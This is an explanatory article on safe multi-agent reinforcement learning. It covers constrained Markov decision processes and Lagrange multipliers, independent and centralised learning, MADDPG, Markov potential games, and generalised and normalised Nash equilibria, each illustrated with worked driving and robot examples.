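# Safe and stable multi-agent reinforcement learning with individual objectives and constraints

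## Learning agents in a shared environment

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, each trying to maximize its own reward while keeping certain costs within limits. An agent is a program that chooses actions, such as the controller of a car, a warehouse robot or a radio transmitter. Sharing an environment makes learning difficult because, for example, a car's delay and collision risk depend on how the other cars drive, and their controllers are learning too. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) lists applications including multi-robot control, autonomous driving, and wireless networks with limits on average latency or transmission power.

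### One agent and its reward

The standard model for a single learner is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ according to a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

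Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The discounted return is

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of scale: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Jordan and colleagues take that reading literally and give their games a random stopping time. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π when the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution μ. The agent's problem is to find a policy that makes J(π) as large as possible.

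Most algorithms get there through two auxiliary quantities. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and only then follows π. The Q-function satisfies a recursive identity, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the next state s′, drawn from P, and the next action a′, drawn from π. For the optimal policy, the same equation holds with the best next action in place of the average over a′.

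A small example from Murphy illustrates the recursion. An agent stands in a vertical corridor with three inner cells, numbered 1 to 3 from top to bottom, and an exit at each end. Leaving through the bottom exit earns 1, and every other step earns 0. Take γ = 0.9 and suppose the agent acts optimally after its first step. In cell 3, a step down reaches the bottom exit and earns 1, so Q(3, down) = 1. In cell 2, a step down earns nothing but leads to cell 3, so Q(2, down) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. By the same reasoning, Q(1, down) = 0.81. A step up from cell 3 leads to cell 2, so Q(3, up) is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In every cell, down has the higher Q-value, so the agent can choose the right action by comparing Q-values, without planning ahead.

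### Learning without a model

An agent that knew P could compute all this directly, but reinforcement learning mostly deals with agents that do not know P. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates model-based methods, which explicitly learn a model of the system and use it to solve the decision problem, from model-free methods, which use only sample trajectories from interaction with the system. Model-free methods are simpler but can need a great many interactions to find a good policy. This matters for safety because an agent with no model and no prior knowledge usually has to incur a cost before it can learn that the cost exists.

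A model-free agent can still use the Bellman equation. After observing one transition from s to s′, it compares the two sides of the equation and moves its estimate a little way towards the right-hand side:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size η is a small positive number. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, these updates converge to the correct values under suitable conditions. They may diverge if a neural network replaces the table, because the target on the right-hand side contains the estimate that the update is changing.

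Actor-critic methods use this update for half of the work. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as a form of policy search in which a learned value guides the improvement of the policy. In the modern versions there are usually two neural networks. One, the critic, estimates Q or V from the observed transitions. The other, the actor, is the policy itself, with adjustable parameters θ. After each action the algorithm looks at the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better that action is than the policy's average in that state. It then changes θ so as to make the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

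θ ← θ + η [Q(s, a) − V(s)] ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the (log) probability of a. One could drop the critic and use the raw return of each episode, but those returns vary so much from episode to episode that learning becomes slow. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that matters later, follows the same scheme and adds a bonus for randomness in the policy.

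### Adding a cost and a budget

Reward alone is an awkward way to express a safety requirement. A designer who subtracts a penalty for collisions has to guess how large it should be, and a wrong guess produces either a reckless agent or a useless one. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two things apart. Alongside the reward, the environment emits a cost c(s, a), and the designer sets a budget d. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) charge a cost when a robot touches a pillar, enters a hazardous area or knocks into a fragile vase. Write C(π) for the expected discounted cost of policy π. The problem becomes

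maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose a delivery vehicle chooses between two routes, and each trip is one episode. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 40, while the slow route earns 4 and incurs no cost. The average cost per trip may not exceed 10. Always taking the fast route would break this limit, so the best policy takes it on a quarter of trips, for an average reward of 5.5 at an average cost of 10. The optimal policy therefore randomises, which is never necessary in a finite decision process without constraints. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with the general result that a finite constrained process has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to be random.

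To solve such a problem by learning, most algorithms turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost, in units of reward. For any fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an ordinary decision problem with the reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm will do. What remains is to find the right price. The usual rule raises it when the agent overspends and lowers it when the agent underspends:

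λ ← max(0, λ + step × (measured cost − budget))

The outer maximum stops the price from going negative, which would pay the agent for causing harm. (Kushwaha and colleagues print the rule without it, though they too require λ ≥ 0.) For the delivery vehicle, take a step of 0.004 and a starting price of zero, and let the vehicle choose its best route at each price:

| Update | λ before | Fast route, net of price | Slow route | Route taken | Measured cost | λ after |
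|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | fast | 40 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 4 | fast | 40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 4 | slow | 0 | 0.20 |

If the updates continue, the price falls through 0.16 to 0.12, the vehicle returns to the fast route, and the cycle repeats. The vehicle drives fast on one trip in four, so its average cost over each full cycle exactly equals the budget, but none of the individual policies it uses solves the problem. The correct price is 0.15, where both routes are equally good once the price is taken into account. Even at that price, a vehicle that simply picks a best route won't necessarily mix the two in the right proportion.

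Practical algorithms update the policy in small gradient steps instead of switching directly to the best one, which reduces the oscillations but does not eliminate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this instability as a widely recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier.

A Lagrange multiplier is enough to solve a constrained problem with one agent and a finite process because the problem can be written as a linear program. If the policy is represented by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action, both reward and cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. Linear programs have strong duality, so the best reward achievable under the constraint equals the minimum, over all multipliers, of the Lagrangian's maximum over policies. In the vehicle example both are 5.5. This guarantee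 does not extend to several agents with neural-network policies. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) states the duality result as motivation for its multiplier update, but relies on measured violation rates because its own problem is non-convex and only partly observed.

### Several agents

A Markov game extends the decision process to n agents, and a constrained Markov game adds costs and budgets. Jordan and colleagues credit the constrained version to Altman and Shwartz in 2000. In full, it consists of:

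- a set of agents, 1 to n, and a set of states S;
- for each agent i a set of actions Aᵢ, so that a joint action is a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the joint action;
- for each agent i a reward rᵢ(s, a), a cost cᵢ(s, a) and a budget dᵢ;
- a starting distribution μ and a discount factor γ.

Each agent has its own policy πᵢ, and π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is the joint policy. Agent i's expected discounted reward is Jᵢ(π), and its expected discounted cost is Cᵢ(π). Its objective is to maximize Jᵢ(π) subject to the constraint Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ. When the agents share one limit on a joint cost, the symbols c, C(π) and d have no index. The multiplier for agent i's own constraint is λᵢ.

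Jᵢ and Cᵢ both depend on the joint policy, but agent i controls only its own part of it. If a second vehicle joins the earlier example, the fast route might cost a vehicle 40 when it is alone there and 80 when the other is there too. If each vehicle independently takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips, the first vehicle's average cost rises from 10 to 12.5, which puts it over budget even though its own policy has not changed. For both to stay within a budget of 10 while taking the fast route equally often, each would have to cut its use of that route to about 21 per cent of trips. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) makes the general point that each agent has to meet its own safety constraints and also take account of those of others.

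Published work uses the name "constrained Markov game" for models that differ in whether agents have individual or shared rewards and constraints. Ji and colleagues give each agent its own costs and thresholds but one common reward, and describe their setting as fully cooperative. Each agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action, so other agents affect it only through the state. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses one reward, one cost and one budget for the whole team. Jordan and colleagues give each agent its own reward. They also list a cost function for each agent, but assume that these functions are all identical and leave the harder case of differing costs to future work.

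| Model | Reward | Cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| General form | one per agent | one per agent | one per agent |
| Jordan and colleagues | one per agent | common | common |
| Ji and colleagues | common | one or more per agent | one per cost |
| *SafeDiSTL* | common | common | common |

Agents can also have directly opposed goals, as in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies a two-player zero-sum game whose constraints couple the players' decisions. A theorem about one of these models does not automatically apply to the others.

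### What each agent may see

Algorithms for these games also differ in the information they give each agent. Under independent learning, an agent learns only from its own experience. In the version Jordan and colleagues use, it observes the shared state, its own action, its own reward and the cost. It never observes the other agents' actions or policies, during or after training.

Independent learning is useful because an agent does not need to represent joint actions, of which ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625. It also needs no data from competitors, who may not want to share it, or a central node that can communicate with everyone, which may not exist. The drawback is that each agent's environment changes as the others learn. When the second vehicle joins the road, the first finds that the average cost of the fast route has risen from 40 to 50, but it cannot tell from its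 own record whether the road or another driver has changed. If the others held their policies fixed, the agent would face an ordinary constrained decision process and could use the methods above. But having agents take turns learning requires coordination, which independent learning rules out.

Centralised training with decentralised execution relaxes the restriction during training only. Training often takes place in a simulator, where the full state and joint action are available, so a critic may use both to estimate Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). Each actor receives only what its agent will have in use, an observation oᵢ that may reveal just part of the state. After training, the critics are no longer needed, and each agent acts on πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) alone. One reward critic can serve a whole team with a common reward, but agents with individual rewards need separate value estimates because the same joint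 action can be good for one and bad for another.

An agent in a constrained Markov game therefore has to pursue its own objective while being safe and stable. Because each agent has its own objective, there is usually no joint policy that is best for everyone, so theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Safety means, at a minimum, that the agent keeps its expected cost within its budget. Stability has two meanings in this literature. Machine learning researchers usually mean that policies converge during learning instead of cycling as the delivery vehicle's did. Control engineers mean that the controlled system, under fixed policies, stays near its target or returns to it. They often prove this with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system moves. Neither kind of stability implies the other. A fleet of cars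 can converge on policies that make the traffic surge and brake forever. It can also drive smoothly throughout a training run that never converges.

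## When each agent has its own objective

An agent has an individual objective if it maximises its own expected return Jᵢ(π) and gives no weight to the returns of the others. Several other settings look much the same on paper, and what separates them is the quantity each agent tries to increase:

| Setting | What agent i maximises |
|---|---|
| Individual objectives | Jᵢ(π) |
| Team reward | J(π), the same for every agent |
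| Summed local rewards | J₁(π) + … + Jₙ(π) |
| Zero-sum contest between two agents | Jᵢ(π), where J₁ = −J₂ |

When a learning algorithm uses agents' local rewards to raise their total, the agents share a team reward, r = r₁ + … + rₙ, which no single agent observes in full. An agent will accept a loss whenever the others gain more than it loses. This case causes the most confusion because each agent receives its own reward signal, so the environment's description matches that of a game with individual objectives. In a zero-sum contest, the agents do have individual objectives, but they have nothing to gain from cooperating.

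### Two drivers at a merge

Suppose two cars reach a merge at the same moment, and each driver can yield or push ahead.

| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Reward to driver 1 | Reward to driver 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Yield | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Yield | Push | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Push | Yield | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Push | Push | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both drivers learn to maximise the sum of their rewards, yielding adds 2 to the sum whatever the other driver does, so both yield and the total is 6. If each driver learns to maximise only its own reward, pushing earns it 4 rather than 3 when the other yields, and 1 rather than 0 when the other pushes, so both push and the total is 2.

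The second algorithm did its task, which was to find the best choice for each driver given what the other was doing. The totals don't show that it is worse, because a total of 6 is a sign of success only if the designer wanted to maximise the total. The game isn't zero-sum, since both drivers prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1).

### Nash equilibrium

To state the Nash equilibrium precisely, write π₋ᵢ for the policies of all agents except i, and Vᵢ(s, π) for agent i's expected return from state s. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a joint policy π* as a Nash policy if

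Vᵢ(s, πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ. In an ε-Nash policy, no agent can gain more than ε by switching. The comparison is between whole policies, so it includes the effect of a switch on the states that the agent will meet later. When agents also have budgets, the definition has to restrict which switches count.

At the merge, (Push, Push) is the only Nash equilibrium. (Yield, Yield) is not one, because either driver would gain 1 by pushing. But since neither can gain more than 1, it is an ε-Nash policy with ε = 1. An approximate equilibrium may therefore be very different from an exact one unless ε is small compared with the rewards.

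Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Markov α-Potential Games* that every finite discounted Markov game has at least one Nash equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Computing one is intractable in general. A game may also have several equilibria, and Leonardos and colleagues point out that the same agent can receive different returns in different equilibria. A game with individual objectives often lacks the single optimal value that serves as a benchmark for a learner in a single-agent problem.

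### Why the target moves

Suppose driver 2 yields with probability q. Driver 1 then earns 1 + 3q on average by pushing. Early in training q might be 0.9, which makes pushing worth 3.7. Once driver 2 has learned to push nine times out of ten, q is 0.1 and pushing is worth 1.3 to driver 1, even though the road and the rewards have not changed.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, write out the decision process that one agent faces while the others keep their policies fixed. In terms of rewards, it is

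r̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] and P̃ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = E[P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]

where the averages run over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ, drawn from π₋ᵢ. Both expressions depend on π₋ᵢ, so they change whenever another agent updates its policy. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that papers often overlook it when they justify single-agent algorithms by treating the other agents as part of the environment.

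*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes two practical consequences. One concerns the replay buffer, a store of past transitions that many algorithms learn from repeatedly. Driver 1's buffer may still hold hundreds of merges from when driver 2 usually yielded, and these now give a misleading estimate of what pushing is worth.

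The other consequence is noise. An agent's reward varies with actions that it doesn't observe, so its estimate of which way to change its policy becomes less reliable as the number of agents grows. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with N agents that share a common reward and initially choose between two actions at random. If the reward arrives only when all of them pick action 1, a single trial points the policies in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. (The published statement pays the reward whenever all the actions agree, but then the true gradient at that starting point is zero by symmetry.)

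### A critic for each agent

To deal with these problems, Lowe and colleagues gave each agent its own centralised critic, Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x is information about the state, typically all the agents' observations. Their algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), relies on the fact that the probability of the next state, given the current state and all the actions, does not depend on the policies that produced those actions. For example, if driver 1 pushed, driver 2 yielded and driver 1 received a reward of 4, that remains a correct record of driver 1's reward for that pair of actions even if driver 2 behaves differently later.

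Training repeats the following steps:

1. Each agent acts on its own observation, with some noise added for exploration. The buffer stores x, all the actions, all the rewards and the next x′.
2. For each agent i, the algorithm draws a batch from the buffer and computes the target yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′), where aₖ′ is the action that agent k's policy would now choose at x′. It uses slowly updated copies of the networks here, so that the target does not jump about.
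3. It adjusts Qᵢ to reduce the squared difference from yᵢ.
4. It adjusts agent i's actor so that the chosen action moves in the direction that raises Qᵢ.

The critic only partly removes non-stationarity. Old transitions stay usable, but the target in step 2 still contains the other agents' current policies, so the correct Qᵢ keeps changing as they learn. Step 2 also requires access to those policies, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. As an alternative, Lowe and colleagues had each agent fit a model of the others' policies to their observed actions. On a communication task, agents with these imperfect models succeeded as often as agents with the true policies.

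At the merge, the two drivers would need separate critics because (Push, Yield) is worth 4 to one and 0 to the other.

Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm it extends, in small simulated worlds without safety constraints. In one task with a common reward, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. The listener reached the right one 84.0 per cent of the time under MADDPG and 32.0 per cent under DDPG. In a task with opposed rewards, slow predators chased faster prey. MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, compared with 10.3 when the algorithms swapped roles. All the competitive tasks set one side against another, so they are weaker evidence about agents like the two drivers, whose interests partly coincide.

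*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes MADDPG as no longer widely used, although researchers have adopted its centralised critic extensively. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that newer methods such as MAPPO, a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation, often perform better. Both texts deal with cooperative teams and replace the separate critics with a shared one. The original design has lasted longer in settings where agents have mixed interests. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) still presents MADDPG as a prominent algorithm for cooperative and competitive environments.

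A better critic estimates an agent's return more accurately but does not change the agent's objective. Two drivers trained with MADDPG would still have the same incentive to push at the merge.

### Games with a potential

MADDPG comes with no proof that its agents reach an equilibrium. The clearest guarantees for individual rewards cover a class called Markov potential games. Leonardos and colleagues define a Markov game as belonging to this class if there is a single function Φ such that

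Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every state s, every agent i, any two policies πᵢ and πᵢ′ of that agent, and any policies π₋ᵢ of the others. Whenever one agent alone changes its policy, the change in Φ equals the change in that agent's return.

A common reward satisfies the definition immediately. All agents then have the same value function V, and Φ = V will do. Individual rewards can satisfy it too, because the definition is equivalent to

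Vᵢ(s, π) = Φ(s, π) + Uᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ)

where Uᵢ can differ from agent to agent but does not depend on agent i's own policy.

In the merge, the number of drivers who push is a potential of this kind. Switching from Yield to Push always earns a driver exactly 1 more and raises the count by 1. The remaining term U₁ is 3 if driver 2 yields and −1 if driver 2 pushes. That term contains all the harm driver 2 can do to driver 1, and driver 1 cannot change it. The potential is highest at (Push, Push), where the total reward is lowest. Economists measure this kind of inefficiency by the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome a central planner could arrange. Here the total reward is 2 at the worst equilibrium and 6 at the best outcome. Leonardos and colleagues leave open how far the known bounds on this ratio extend from one-shot games to Markov potential games.

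A potential makes individual learning tractable because it turns many separate learning problems into one. Uᵢ does not change with agent i's policy, so Vᵢ and Φ have the same gradient with respect to πᵢ. If every agent takes a gradient step on its own return, together they take one gradient step on Φ, even though no agent knows Φ or observes the others' policies. If the steps are small enough, Φ never falls, and because it is bounded, it cannot keep rising by large amounts. The agents therefore eventually reach a joint policy where Φ is nearly flat in every direction. Leonardos and colleagues show that no agent can then gain much by changing its own policy, however large the change, so the joint policy is approximately Nash, though it may not be the equilibrium with the highest potential.

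With exact gradients, the agents need at most on the order of 1/ε² updates to reach an ε-Nash policy. If they estimate gradients from sampled experience, the bound grows to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. Jordan and colleagues report that later work on games without constraints lowered the exponent to 4.5 for independent learners and to 3 for agents that take turns updating.

Leonardos and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight agents choosing among four facilities. Each agent earned more at a crowded facility, but if more than four chose the same one, the game moved to a state where everyone earned much less. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best-paying facilities. The researchers used a step size thousands of times larger than their theorem allows. When they made the steps ten times larger still, learning did not converge consistently.

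A game can lack a potential even when the rewards in each state have one. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two agents, A and B, and two states. A earns 2 per step in state 0 and B earns 2 per step in state 1, whatever they do. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the game stays in its current state if the picks match and moves to the other state if they differ. In state 0, A therefore wants to match and B wants to differ. If both start by picking 0, B gains by switching to 1, then A gains by switching to 1, B by switching back to 0, and A by switching back to 0, which returns them to where they started. A potential would have to rise at all four switches and still end at its original value, so none exists. Neither agent can affect what it earns in a given state, so the conflict comes entirely from their control over which state comes next. If their actions did not affect transitions,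 a potential in each state would be enough to give one for the whole game.

### Games that nearly have a potential

Most games with individual rewards have no exact potential function, so Guo and colleagues allow an approximate one. They define a candidate function's error as the largest gap between an agent's gain from changing its policy and the corresponding change in the function. The game's α is the smallest error achievable within a broad class of bounded functions. When α = 0, the game is a Markov potential game. Any joint policy that maximises the best candidate is an α-Nash policy, which means no agent can gain more than α by changing its policy alone.

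Every finite Markov game is an α-potential game for some α, so the label is informative only when α is small. One favourable case is a near-team game, where each agent's reward is a common reward plus a private term no larger than κ. Guo and colleagues prove that α is then at most 2κ/(1 − γ)². For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, this bound is 20, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 10. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. The private terms change any return by at most κ/(1 − γ), so if the common part of the return serves as the potential, the error is at most 2κ/(1 − γ), which is 2 in this case. Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates also grow much more slowly with γ than their formula.

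A positive α limits what further training can achieve. Guo and colleagues measure learning by Nash regret, which is the most any agent could gain by deviating at each update, averaged over training. Their bound for independent gradient steps has one term that shrinks as the number of updates grows and another, proportional to N²α, that does not. They also assume the agents know their exact Q-values. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) removes that assumption and claims the first finite-time guarantee for agents that learn continuously, each from a single observed cost per step and without synchronised updates.

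Other recent work studies how to find a good approximate potential and how to learn with one. *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (2026) formulates the search as a distributed computation in which each player needs to evaluate only its own utility. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies independent gradient learning in a standard control model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. When the agents affect one another asymmetrically, their individual gradients do not together form the gradient of a single function, so the algorithm keeps some policy parameters within fixed bounds to limit the mismatch.

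If α is large, a different kind of structure may still help. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) lets each agent's reward depend in any way on everyone's states and actions, but requires each agent's state to respond only to its own actions. Agents that observe only their local states and rewards then reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would have done much better on average by committing to one fixed policy throughout. This guarantee is weaker than Nash equilibrium. The algorithm reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium only if the game also meets a stability condition.

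## Individual and shared constraints, and equilibrium under them

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each agent compares its policy with every other policy it could adopt. When agents have budgets, some of those policies would exceed a budget. Which policies would do so depends on which agents incur the cost and which agents can change it.

### Three kinds of constraint

In a warehouse with several robots, each robot may have a limit on the wear of its own motors, which depends only on how it drives. It may also have to keep its battery from running flat, which depends partly on whether other robots let it reach a charger. The robots may share a limit on how often two of them meet in a narrow corridor.

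| Constraint | Condition | Example | What other agents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, own behaviour only | Cᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ dᵢ | Motor wear | Nothing |
| Individual, but others can raise the cost | Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ | Flat battery | Push agent i over its budget |
| Shared | C(π) ≤ d | Two robots in a corridor | Use up the common budget |

A cost that depends only on the state and the agent's own action can belong in the second row, because other agents influence the state. For example, a robot with a flat battery incurs a cost regardless of what the other robots are doing at that moment, but its battery may be flat because one of them blocked its charger earlier.

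Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008), in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*, describe a case where the agents' objectives conflict but their constraints don't interact. Several mobile phones transmit to one base station, and each has a limit on its average transmission power. A phone's power use depends only on its own choices, but its signal interferes with the others', so the amount of information each phone can send depends on the choices of all of them.

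When no agent's constraints depend on the other agents' policies, a designer can remove the forbidden policies from each agent's options before the game begins and apply the ordinary definition of Nash equilibrium to the rest. Otherwise, one agent's policy affects which policies another may use, and the definition has to change.

### Generalised Nash equilibrium

Write Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) for the set of policies open to agent i when the others use π₋ᵢ. A joint policy π* is a generalised Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the constraints and

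Jᵢ(π*) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

for every agent i and every πᵢ in Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ*). Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, use the example of two cars that each try to follow a planned path, with a limit on the probability that they come too close. At an equilibrium, neither car can follow its path more closely by changing its own policy without breaking that limit.

It is clear which policies belong in Fᵢ when there is a single shared constraint, but individual constraints allow two definitions. Altman and colleagues require an agent's new policy to satisfy only that agent's own constraints. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) requires the resulting joint policy to satisfy every constraint in the game. The second rule allows fewer switches, so any equilibrium under the first is also an equilibrium under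 the second, but not the other way round.

### An agent with no feasible policy

The difference can determine whether an equilibrium exists. Suppose robot B incurs a cost of 1 on any shift when its battery runs flat, and its average cost may not exceed 0.1. Robot A earns more by parking in front of B's only charger, whatever B does, and parking there violates none of A's own constraints. If A parks there on 30 per cent of shifts, B's average cost is at least 0.3, so no policy available to B can satisfy its constraint.

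If A must respect only its own constraints, it will block the charger on every shift. B then has no feasible policy, so the game has no equilibrium. If A must respect B's limit too, there is an equilibrium in which A blocks the charger on one shift in ten and B charges on all the others.

Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that finite constrained Markov games have equilibria in stationary policies, meaning policies that depend only on the current state. Each agent may have its own reward, costs and budgets. Their theorem excludes cases like the blocked charger by assuming that an agent can always meet its constraints with something to spare, a requirement known as a Slater condition. Altman and colleagues later proved a companion result for agents that each control a separate state, as the phones do. They list three conditions:

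- **Ergodicity.** Under any stationary policy, an agent's state process eventually settles into one set of recurring states, so its long-run average cost doesn't depend on where it started.
- **Strong Slater condition.** For some δ > 0, each agent has a policy that keeps all its costs at least δ below budget, whatever the others do.
- **Information.** Agents don't observe their realised costs, because they could use them to work out the others' states and actions.

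Ergodicity matters here because the costs are long-run averages; discounted costs don't need it. The blocked-charger example violates the Slater condition because B's cost reaches 1 when A always blocks the charger. A slow second charger that A cannot reach would fix this. If B's battery then ran flat on only 5 per cent of shifts, the condition would hold with δ = 0.05.

If the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent i's best responses are the solutions of a linear program, as in the single-agent case. The proof uses the spare margin to ensure that small changes in the others' policies don't make agent i's feasible set suddenly shrink or vanish. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a joint policy in which every agent is playing a best response. The proof doesn't provide a way for the agents to learn that policy.

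The strong Slater condition is demanding for a shared constraint because each agent must be able to keep the joint cost within the limit on its own. An equilibrium is easier to guarantee in potential games. Alatur and colleagues show that any policy with the highest potential among feasible joint policies is an equilibrium, so a finite potential game has an equilibrium whenever it has a feasible joint policy. This holds for individual rewards as well as a common one, provided that every agent respects all the constraints.

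### Two robots and a corridor

Having too many equilibria is often a bigger problem than having none. Suppose robots A and B decide independently whether to enter a narrow corridor. A enters with probability p and earns 4p on average, while B enters with probability q and earns 2q on average. Their shared constraint is that the probability of both entering, pq, may not exceed 0.1.

Without the constraint, both robots would always enter. With it, A's best response to q is the smaller of 0.1/q and 1, because that is the largest p that keeps pq within the limit. B's best response to p follows the same rule. So every point with pq = 0.1 and both probabilities between 0.1 and 1 is a generalised Nash equilibrium. Each robot would gain by entering more often, but doing so on its own would break the limit.

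| p | q | A's reward | B's reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.224 | 0.447 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |

Welfare, the sum of the two robots' rewards, varies by more than a factor of two across these equilibria, although the collision risk is the same in all of them. The equilibrium that gives the robots equal rewards has the lowest welfare.

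A robot may get the better equilibrium just by learning faster. If A starts to learn when B already enters every time, A can enter at most one time in ten. A can't enter more often unless B first enters less often, and B has no reason to do so.

With a team reward of 4p + 2q, the same points would be equilibria, but the robots would agree that (1, 0.1) is best. With individual rewards, A prefers (1, 0.1) and B prefers (0.1, 1).

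### Rosen's normalised equilibrium

In 1965, J. B. Rosen proposed a way to choose among such equilibria. At a generalised Nash equilibrium, each agent can have its own multiplier for the shared constraint, so the constraint may weigh more heavily on one agent than on another. Rosen's normalised equilibrium fixes the ratios between these multipliers in advance. The simplest choice is to give every agent the same multiplier, as Ren and Kamgarpour do for their two cars because the constraint is shared.

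In the corridor, a common multiplier λ changes A's objective to 4p − λpq and B's to 2q − λpq. Entering more often is worth 4 − λq to A and 2 − λp to B, per unit of probability. An agent that enters with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 must be indifferent, so this value must be zero. If it always enters, the value can be positive. Three points pass the test:

- At (1, 0.1), B is indifferent when λ = 2. A still gains 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 from entering, so it always enters.
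- At (0.1, 1), A is indifferent when λ = 4. B still gains 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so it always enters.
- At (0.224, 0.447), both are indifferent when λ is about 8.94.

An equal multiplier therefore reduces a continuum of equilibria to three, but these include both the best and the worst for welfare.

Rosen's uniqueness result does not apply because the feasible set is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The points (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both satisfy the limit, but halfway between them each robot enters with probability 0.55. The probability that they meet is then about 0.30, three times the limit.

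The shape of the limit affects which equilibria a common multiplier selects. If the limit is instead p + q ≤ 1.1, which caps the average number of robots that enter, the corner points are the same, and every point on the line segment between them is a generalised Nash equilibrium. However, a common multiplier now selects only (1, 0.1), with λ = 2. With this multiplier, B is indifferent, while A still gains 2 by entering. At (0.1, 1), A would be indifferent only if λ = 4, but B would then stay out.

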